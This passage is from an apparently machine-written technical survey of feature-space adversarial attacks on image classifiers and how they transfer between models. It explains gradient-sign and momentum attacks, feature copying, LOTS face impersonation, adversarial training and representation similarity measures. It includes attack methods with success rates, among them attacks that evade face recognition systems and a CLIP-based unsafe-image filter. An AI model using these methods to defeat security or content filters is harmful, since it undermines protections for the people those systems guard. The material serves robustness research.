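# Feature-space adversarial attacks and how they transfer between models with similar representations

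## Adversarial examples, hidden representations and transfer

A feature-space adversarial attack changes an input to disturb the numbers a neural network computes in a middle layer, called activations, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Most attacks on image classifiers target the answer directly, by looking for a small change to a photograph that turns the label "panda" into some other label. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015) introduced feature-space attacks by changing one image so that its activations resembled those of another.

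An attacker can often use one network to build an altered image that also works against a different network. Researchers call this transfer. A natural explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn similar representations of images, so an attack on one network's representation is also an attack on the other's. Experiments are needed to test how far this explanation holds, and they depend on a few definitions.

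### Layers and hidden representations

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers $x$, usually three colour values per pixel, and returns a score for each possible label. In between, it applies a series of functions, its layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the network as a chain:

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$$

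The first layer takes the image as input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. The output of the last layer, layer $L$, gives the scores. Training adjusts the weights in each layer until the correct label has the highest score for most training images.

If the computation stops after layer $l$, the result is a vector with one number for each neuron in that layer:

$$\phi_l(x) = \left(f^{(l)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(x)$$

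This vector is the hidden representation of $x$ at layer $l$. Its entries are called features or activations interchangeably. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a layer outputs a stack of two-dimensional maps. Researchers usually flatten this stack into a single vector before making comparisons.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single neuron with those that most strongly activated a random weighted mixture of neurons. The two sets looked equally coherent, with handwritten digits in each sharing features such as a lower loop or an upper stroke. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons. Two networks might therefore hold much the same information about an image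 even when the numbers in their hidden vectors look nothing alike.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient sign

The same paper named adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly, while a person would notice little or no difference. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$, measured by Euclidean length, for which $x + r$ was still a valid image and received a label they had chosen. They found a nearly invisible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The search was slow because each image needed its own numerical optimisation.

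Later work mostly turns the problem round, fixing how large the change may be and asking for as much damage as possible. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey and benchmark that covers more than a hundred attacks, give the general form:

$$x^{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is larger when the network gives that label a lower probability. The perturbation budget is $\epsilon$. Under the most common norm, $L_\infty$ ($p = \infty$), $\epsilon$ is the most that any single colour value may change. A typical setting is $\epsilon = 16/255$, which allows a change of at most 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

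Researchers still dispute why such small changes do so much harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts from a model with no hidden layers. If the output is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, adding a perturbation $\eta$ shifts it by $w \cdot \eta$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the most damaging choice is $\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves each input value up or down by the full $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ input values and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though the budget stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the output moves by about 10.5, although each value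 changes by less than one percent of its range. Random noise of the same size moves the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, count the cause of adversarial examples as an open question and list objections to the linear account, for instance that it may fail when perturbations are large. The attack that came out of it has lasted better than the theory. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

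$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ has one entry for each input value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives during training, also computes this gradient in a single pass. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts the corresponding input value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a small maxout network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

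A gradient is accurate only close to the point at which one computes it, and a full step of $\epsilon$ may go well beyond that region. The iterated method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

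The literature abbreviates the iterated method as I-FGSM. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the image by moving any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget. The original experiments changed each colour value by 1 out of 255 per step and used 20 steps for a budget of 16. Many later attacks set the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the image then cannot leave the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative, needs the clipping because it starts from a random point inside the budget.

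### Surrogate, victim and success rate

All of these formulas use the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and the weights. An attacker with black-box access has neither, and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Wang and colleagues count attacks that rely on queries as black-box, while Zhang and colleagues call them gray-box and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who gets nothing from the model under attack.

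In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial image without querying the target model, called the victim. They use white-box methods on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and then submit the image to the victim. The attack transfers if the victim also makes an error on the image.

Any wrong answer will do in an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack the victim has to give one particular wrong answer $t$, so the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ in the loss and steps downhill instead of uphill. The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR. For $N$ adversarial images and an untargeted attack it is

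$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x_i^{adv}) = t_i$. The untargeted formula also counts images that the victim would have got wrong without any attack, and this is one reason why rates from different papers are hard to compare.

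Szegedy and colleagues reported the first adversarial examples and the first evidence that they transfer between models. They trained several small networks on MNIST and tested each one on images built to fool the others. Two of the networks differed only in width, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer of one and 200 in the other. Images built on the wider network fooled the narrower one 20.3% of the time, while images built on the narrower network fooled the wider one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of a larger average size fooled neither. The transfer rates are modest and uneven, but they show that the perturbations depend on more than the accidents of a single training run.

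Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted examples transferred easily between large networks, but targeted examples made with the methods of the time rarely caused another model to predict the chosen label. Targeted examples transferred much more often when they were built using several surrogate models at once, even to the commercial classifier Clarifai.com.

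One explanation for transfer is that different models learn similar features. Another is that their decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where the predicted label changes) lie close together. A third is that the models have similar weights, but Zhang and colleagues note that this does not seem to hold for large networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Only the first explanation directly concerns hidden representations.

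### Momentum

Iteration makes an attack stronger on the surrogate and, oddly, weaker on the victim. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain this as overfitting. Two networks may have similar decision boundaries overall, yet each has small irregular pockets of its own, and an attack that greedily follows the surrogate's gradient tends to end up in one of the surrogate's pockets. Their remedy is to let each step depend on the earlier gradients as well as the current one. With $d_t$ standing for the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_t$, the update is

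$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

The running total $g$ starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values) puts gradients from different steps on one scale, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to plain iteration. At $\mu = 1$, which worked best in the experiments, it adds up all the scaled gradients so far. For example, if the scaled gradients for a single colour value over four steps are 4, 3, −2 and 1 in some small unit, plain iteration moves the value up twice, down once and up again. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 4, 7, 5 and 6, so the value goes up every time, and a passing irregularity in the surrogate does not reverse its direction.

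Dong and colleagues tested all three gradient-sign attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each of which every model classified correctly before the attack. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255. The one-step method fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and Inception-v4 28.2% of the time. Using ten iterations raised the rate on Inception-v3 to 100% but lowered the rate on Inception-v4 to 22.8%. Adding momentum kept the rate on Inception-v3 at 100% and raised the rate on Inception-v4 to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues also measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that the direction was steadier with momentum, as their explanation predicts.

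The same pattern has appeared in newer networks. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same budget, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their victim models included two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Attack success rate (%), Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
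|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Iterated (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Adding momentum to the plain iterative attack roughly doubles its transfer to Inception-v3 and to the transformer. Even with momentum, the attack fools the transformer only about one time in seven, though it almost never fails on its surrogate. Most methods that target hidden features are meant to close this gap, and many of them keep the momentum update and change only the quantity it maximises.

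### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples alongside or instead of ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed throughout training to match the current weights. Their MNIST network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the ones it still misclassified was 81.4%.

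*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the procedure as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Networks trained with a multi-step attack such as PGD for the inner maximisation resisted multi-step attacks.

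Adversarially trained models are also hard to fool with transfer attacks. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the momentum attack built on Inception-v3 fooled adversarially trained versions of the same architecture only about 15% of the time. When the attack used six surrogate models instead of one, its success rate against one of these models rose to 40.3%.

### Changing the input and changing the activations

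Two different procedures are called attacks on hidden features. We can distinguish them by splitting the network at some layer into an early part $\phi$, which produces the features, and a later part $h$, which turns the features into label scores.

In a feature-guided attack, the attacker adds $\delta$ to the input image and judges each candidate $\delta$ by its effect on the features, for example by how far $\phi(x + \delta)$ lies from $\phi(x)$. An activation perturbation adds a vector $v$ directly to the hidden layer, without changing the image.

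```
Feature-guided attack:
image + δ  →  early layers  →  moved features  →  later layers  →  wrong label

Activation perturbation:
image  →  early layers  →  features + v  →  later layers  →  wrong label
```

The first procedure yields $h(\phi(x + \delta))$ and the second $h(\phi(x) + v)$. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes data-space from representation-space attacks by where the perturbation is added. A feature-guided attack is a data-space attack by this definition, even though it uses hidden features to choose the perturbation.

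A feature-guided attack produces an ordinary image file, which anyone can submit to any model that accepts images. Adding $v$ requires access to the running network's internals, and trying the same $v$ on a victim model requires that model to have a layer of the same width. An activation perturbation may also put the later layers in a state that no input could produce, because an activation vector need not correspond to any possible image.

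Perturbation budgets for hidden layers are not comparable across networks either. A pixel limit of 16 out of 255 means the same thing for every image network, but the typical size of an activation depends on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried adversarial training with perturbations on the hidden layers. In networks with unbounded activations, the activations grew so large that the fixed perturbation became negligible, so the researchers usually preferred to perturb the input.

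### Cosine similarity and CKA

To test whether similar representations explain transfer, we need a numerical measure of similarity. Suppose two networks process the same $N$ inputs. Let $X$ be the table of activations at a chosen layer of the first network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the second.

The simplest measure compares the tables row by row. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and averaging over inputs gives

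$$\cos(X, Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th rows. The score runs from −1 to 1. It requires layers of equal width, and it assumes that the first neuron in one network corresponds to the first neuron in the other, the second to the second, and so on. Nothing in ordinary training brings that about. Klabunde and colleagues also describe an "aligned" cosine similarity, which first rotates one space to fit the other as well as possible. That is a different measure, and its values can be much higher.

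Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids matching neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Its linear form, after subtracting from each column its own average, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\ \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is easier to grasp in another form. For each network, make an $N \times N$ table of the dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs. This table records which inputs the network treats as alike. Linear CKA is exactly the cosine similarity between the two tables, each written out as one long vector. It lies between 0 and 1, and the two layers may differ in width.

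Rotating all of a network's activation vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, and so leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues consider this desirable because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and reordering them is a special case of such a transformation. They don't want a measure to ignore all invertible linear transformations, such as stretching, because it would then give the same score to all full-rank representations whenever a layer had at least as many neurons as there were inputs. A high CKA does not guarantee that two networks behave alike. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similarity in representations and similarity in outputs do not always occur together, and that networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations.

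A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let the first network represent four inputs as the points (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and let the second represent them as the same points turned by 90 degrees counterclockwise: (0,1), (0,−1), (−1,0) and (1,0). Each point is at a right angle to its counterpart, so all four cosines are 0 and the average is 0. For CKA, the columns already average to zero, and the products are

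$$X^\top X = Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{8} \cdot \sqrt{8} = 8$, so CKA is 1. The two networks' representations are therefore identical by CKA, even though they are completely dissimilar by cosine similarity. This difference matters for the later experiments on transfer.

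## Copying another image's hidden representation

Sabour and colleagues altered one photograph, the source image, until its features resembled those of another, the guide image. In one of their examples the source is a car and the guide is a dog. The finished picture still looks like the car, but its activations at the chosen layer are almost those of the dog. With $x_s$ for the source, $x_g$ for the guide and $\phi_l$ for the representation at layer $l$, the attacker solves

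$$x^{adv} = \underset{\|x - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\ \left\|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x_g)\right\|_2^2$$

The formula doesn't include a label, so if the network labels the car as a dog, it is because the layers after layer $l$ receive nearly the same numbers as they would for the dog image.

### Solving for the image

The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the image is $2J^\top(\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x_g))$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each feature changes with each input value. Backpropagation computes this product without building the table. Sabour and colleagues passed the gradient to L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients to take better steps than plain gradient descent. The final B stands for bounds, which here are the limits that the $L_\infty$ budget sets for each colour value.

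Most of the experiments used a budget of 10 out of 255, with larger budgets only for layers near the input. At that size the changes were hard to see, and the guide was not visible in any of the altered images. Most tests used layer FC7 of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. This layer outputs 4,096 numbers and feeds directly into the class scores.

### How close the copies came

Sabour and colleagues measured success by a distance ratio:

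$$\frac{\|\phi_l(x^{adv}) - \phi_l(x_g)\|_2}{\|\phi_l(x_s) - \phi_l(x_g)\|_2}$$

The ratio is 1 before the attack and would be 0 for a perfect copy. If it is below one half, the altered image's representation must be closer to the guide's than to the source's. At FC7, the average ratio was 0.32 with a budget of 5, 0.12 with a budget of 10 and 0.05 with a budget of 25.

Early layers were harder to copy. At the second convolutional layer, the ratio was still 0.66 with a budget of 10. The larger number of features in early layers does not seem to explain this. CaffeNet takes in 154,587 values, so the attacker can adjust about 38 of them for every feature at FC7, and fewer per feature at the second convolution. But the normalisation layer that follows this convolution has fewer than a quarter as many features, and its ratio was also 0.66.

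For 100 random pairs, with FC7 as the layer and a budget of 10, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. Five other networks, two of them trained wholly or partly to recognise scenes, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from the activations at several depths. Reconstructions from the lower layers resembled the source and those from higher layers resembled the guide, with the change usually occurring at the layer the attack targeted.

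Other networks misclassified 54% of the finished images on average, though usually not as the guide's class. This untargeted rate may include images that a network would have misclassified anyway. Copying features at FC7 therefore worked very well as a targeted attack on the surrogate and moderately well as an untargeted attack on the other networks.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* suggests a reason. The study synthesised inputs to match a natural input's activations in one network. When the match was at a late stage, people typically could not recognise the result, and other networks did poorly on mostly the same inputs. Two images with matching late features in one network may therefore have very different features in another. Later attacks nonetheless used feature matching for targeted transfer by choosing the layer more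 carefully.

### Whether the copied features look natural

An altered image could land near the guide but in a region of feature space that no real photograph reaches. Sabour and colleagues checked for this in several ways, the simplest of which was to compare nearest neighbours. The altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7 in 71% of 100 CaffeNet pairs, and shared at least two in 95%. The figures for GoogLeNet were 87% and 100%.

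Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered images fit the local shape of the data. Natural images fill only a small part of feature space, and close to any one of them that part may be roughly flat. The researchers took 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, fitted a Gaussian model that spreads mostly along a plane, and shifted the plane to pass through the guide. They then scored the altered image under the model, along with the five held-out neighbours and the 41st to 50th nearest. The plane accounted well for the altered images whether the guide came from the training set or the validation set, and the researchers concluded that the weakness belongs to the representation itself and is not a failure to generalise.

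A plane fits badly where the data are sparse or sharply curved, so they added a test that assumes no plane. Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the features of the 15 reference neighbours, $g$ those of the guide and $z$ those of the point under test. The angular consistency is

$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(x_i - z)\cdot(x_i - g)}{\|x_i - z\|\,\|x_i - g\|}$$

This is the cosine between the directions to each neighbour from $z$ and from $g$, averaged over the neighbours. From a point far outside the cluster, all the neighbours lie in much the same direction, so the score is low. The score is close to 1 if the neighbours lie in nearly the same directions from $z$ as from $g$. The results looked similar to those for the plane.

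All of these tests centre on the guide, and the optimiser has already moved the image's features toward it, so good scores are partly to be expected. The comparison with label-based attacks is more informative. Sabour and colleagues made adversarial images with the older method of Szegedy and colleagues, which aims only at a wrong label, and centred the Gaussian model on each image's own nearest neighbour. These images still fitted the model poorly.

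The two kinds of image also reach their wrong answers by different routes. In CaffeNet a neuron either outputs zero or is active, and one can count the active neurons that two images share as a percentage of those active for either:

| Active neurons shared with the source (%) | Feature copying | Label-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78 | 94 |
| Third convolutional layer | 60 | 85 |
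| Fifth convolutional layer | 33 | 70 |
| FC7 | 12 | 39 |

Feature copying replaces the source image's activations, more completely in deeper layers, whereas a label-based attack changes the model's final decision while leaving most of those activations in place.

### LOTS, an early relative

Natural-looking features matter in practice because some systems rely on them directly. Face recognition software often discards the class scores and compares deep features by distance. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked such systems with a cheaper solver. Their layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS) also follows the gradient of the squared feature distance, but it divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry and takes a step:

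$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\nabla_x}{\max|\nabla_x|}, \qquad \nabla_x = \nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|t - \phi_l(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Each step moves the most influential colour value by one unit out of 255 and the others by less, whereas a sign-based step would move them all equally. The target $t$ can be any feature vector. Rozsa and colleagues used the average features of a person's photographs, and stopped when the system accepted the match or after 500 steps. They set no limit on the total change to the image, but afterwards measured how visible it was using a perceptual similarity score.

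The LOTS experiments used photographs of twelve people to try to impersonate each of the 2,622 identities in the VGG Face dataset. Every attempt succeeded against systems that compared features by Euclidean or cosine distance. About 98% succeeded against the complete classifier, with slightly more visible changes to the photographs. *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining the decisions of image and face recognition networks, uses the LOTS update step.

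Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used the method to attack Openmax, a defence that replaces a classifier's final layer. Openmax compares an image's vector of raw class scores with the average vector for each class and can answer "unknown". When the attacker aimed at an artificial vector, very high for the wanted class and very low for the rest, between 64.5% and 91.0% of attempts succeeded, depending on which of eight photographs was the source. When the attacker copied the wanted class's average vector instead, at least 97% succeeded for every photograph, because Openmax checks for unusual scores and the copied scores were typical of the class.

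### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues had traced adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly. If that also explained feature copying, an attacker should be able to replace the network by its linear approximation at the source,

$$\phi_l(x) \approx \phi_l(x_s) + J_s\,(x - x_s)$$

solve the easier problem, and obtain an image that works on the real network. Sabour and colleagues tried it. The resulting images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance. The full attack reached 50% or less at every layer they tested down to the second convolution, given a large enough budget.

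The table of shared neurons suggests why. In a network of this type, the Jacobian depends on which neurons are active, and few of the FC7 neurons that were active for the source image are still active by the end of the attack. A linear approximation computed at the source image therefore describes pathways that are mostly inactive for the final image.

Newer networks may behave differently. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, applied the same matching objective to ImageBind, a large model that embeds images, text and other data in one space, and to several other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin. Plain gradient descent, over thousands of small steps, matched the features of any image they chose with changes too small to notice. They also found the linear model a good local approximation, because the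 rates of change predicted by the Jacobian agreed with measured ones, and the embedding changed roughly linearly along the straight line from a source image to its altered version. However, they did not repeat the linearised attack, and the straight-line result comes from a single pair of images. Perhaps their most useful finding is that the embedding changed about a hundred times faster along the directions the attack took than along random ones.

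### Networks with random weights

Sabour and colleagues next tested whether the attack depends on training. They ran it on untrained versions of CaffeNet with random weights. In one version, they drew the weights from the distribution normally used to start training. In the other, they made these weights orthonormal, so that a layer's weight vectors had equal length and were perpendicular to one another.

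| Average distance ratio at FC7 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Random, plain | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The orthonormal network was as easy to attack as the trained one, and the plain random network was harder to attack only when the allowed perturbation was small. The paper concludes that the network's structure may be one significant factor in the attack's success.

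Theory has since supported the general point for label-based attacks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that fully connected networks with random weights have adversarial examples in the direction of the gradient, however wide the layers are. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, the usual scaling of the weights keeps both the output and the length of its gradient of order 1 as $d$ grows. A step only slightly longer than order 1 is therefore enough to flip the output's sign, and such a step is negligible compared with the length of the input. The proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in the whole neighbourhood of the input.

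Training does not necessarily change this. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the vulnerability of common networks at initialisation grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and reports experiments in which this held throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) shows that networks whose weights stay close to their starting values remain vulnerable whatever the training algorithm. However, these results concern changing the sign of a single output, which is much easier than matching 4,096 hidden values.

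### Where copying failed

Attacks on small images and handwritten digits often did not work until Sabour and colleagues raised the budget so far that traces of the guide showed. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) reports a similar problem with the feature-copying attack on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, using budgets of 0.3 and 0.1 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the resulting images were ambiguous to people too, which makes them weak evidence of a flaw in the network.

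The other failure involved CaffeNet after further training on the Flickr Style dataset, which labels photographs by visual style. Copying the class scores still worked, but at FC7 the optimiser often stopped far from the guide. Sabour and colleagues guessed that the extra training had distorted the general-purpose features, making Euclidean distance at FC7 less meaningful. Only the weights had changed up to FC7, so architecture alone can't determine whether the attack works.

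### Adversarially trained networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, gave much stronger evidence for the role of training. They compared ordinary and adversarial training in the same architecture, ResNet-50. The adversarial training used perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then minimised the distance between the source's and guide's features in the last layer before the class scores. Sabour and colleagues used the same objective, but here any limit on the change to the source applies to the change's Euclidean length.

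With practically no limit on the change to the source image, the optimiser matched the guide's features on the ordinary network with an image that still looked like the source, whereas on the adversarially trained network the final image looked like the guide. This second result also held for different starting images, for pure noise as the starting point, and for guides from classes outside the training data.

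Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the source image could change and plotted the remaining feature distance against that limit. With the ordinary network, they could come close to the guide's features while staying near the source, but the adversarially trained network required a limit much larger than the 3 used in training. Even the partial matches made under a tight limit showed some of the guide's visible features.

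These distances can't be compared directly with Sabour's, because Engstrom and colleagues divided by the length of the guide's feature vector instead of the starting distance, and the pixel budgets differ too. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 10 out of 255 per value allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 15, five times the training radius. The evidence comes from comparing the two ResNets, which had the same architecture and faced the same attack.

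The unlimited runs suggest that adversarial training does more than make features respond less to small changes. If that were its only effect, the attacker would need a bigger change of the same meaningless kind. The optimiser could have used large amounts of noise in these runs, but it produced something like the guide instead. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already found that perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks tend to show visible traits of the other class.

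Together with the random-weight experiments, this explains the vulnerability fairly clearly. A large network is open to feature copying even before training. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on natural photographs but does not directly constrain how the features change when pixel values shift slightly, so the vulnerability remains. Adversarial training adds such a constraint but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' robust network classified 57.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Under attack with perturbations of length 3, the robust network classified 35.2% correctly and the ordinary one 0.13%.

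### Later evidence on robust features

The same contrast appears in CLIP models, which are much larger and embed images and captions in a shared space. One training method in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) finds the perturbation that moves an image's embedding farthest from its original value, then adjusts the weights to undo the movement. This is in effect adversarial training against a feature-guided attack, and it uses no labels. The researchers then started from a grey image and maximised the similarity of its embedding to a photograph's. They obtained recognisable pictures from the robust model, sometimes down to small lettering, but only noise from standard CLIP.

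A targeted attack was also run on a filter for unsafe images that labels each picture by its nearest neighbour in embedding space. The attacker altered unsafe images to move their embeddings toward the average embedding of 16 safe images, with a budget of 8 out of 255, twice the budget used to train the robust model. Standard CLIP labelled about 5% of the altered images correctly, and the robust model 75%.

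Engstrom and colleagues further suggested that in robust networks, images may have to look similar to people in order to have similar features. Later studies cast doubt on that claim. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a goose and moved step by step toward one of a terrier, at each step removing the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose". They ended with an image that was almost indistinguishable from the terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. This worked on both an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, although faint traces of the source image sometimes remained. The procedure holds only one class score steady, not the whole feature vector, so it does not directly contradict the inversion results.

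*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) inverted features with an added term that pushes the result away from what people would accept as similar. Under this test, every model matched human perception poorly, including the robust ones. Plain gradient descent on a robust network tends to arrive at an image like the guide image, but other images with much the same features exist. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and found them no closer to the brain than ordinary networks.

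The robustness of a single model's features can also vary between images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the inversion test to a student network that learns robustness from a robust teacher. The reconstructions were coherent only for images that the student could learn to classify robustly. Resistance to label changes also does not guarantee stable features. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares small networks trained on handwritten digits under three adversarial objectives, and finds that ranking the defences by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order to ranking them by the stability of the hidden representation.

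## Aiming at one layer to fool a second network

Other networks often misclassified the images that Sabour and colleagues altered, but seldom as the guide's class. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) tried to turn feature copying into a targeted attack on networks whose weights the attacker cannot see. They drew on transfer learning, in which engineers reuse the middle layers of a trained network for a new task. If the features in those layers are useful outside the network that learned them, changes to those features might also transfer to other networks.

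### The Activation Attack

Their method, the Activation Attack, minimises the distance between the features of the altered image $x$ and those of a guide image $x_g$ at a chosen layer $l$ of the surrogate:

$$J(x) = \left\|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x_g)\right\|_2$$

This is the objective Sabour and colleagues used, except that the distance is not squared. The solver is the momentum update of Dong and colleagues with $\mu = 1$, which requires much less computation than L-BFGS-B. The attack replaces the label loss with the distance $J$ and takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ to reduce $J$. Backpropagation begins at layer $l$, so the surrogate's later layers don't affect the attack.

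To choose a guide image, the researchers picked a target class at random, then took the image from that class whose activations at layer $l$ were furthest from the source image's. They selected from a library of 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet.

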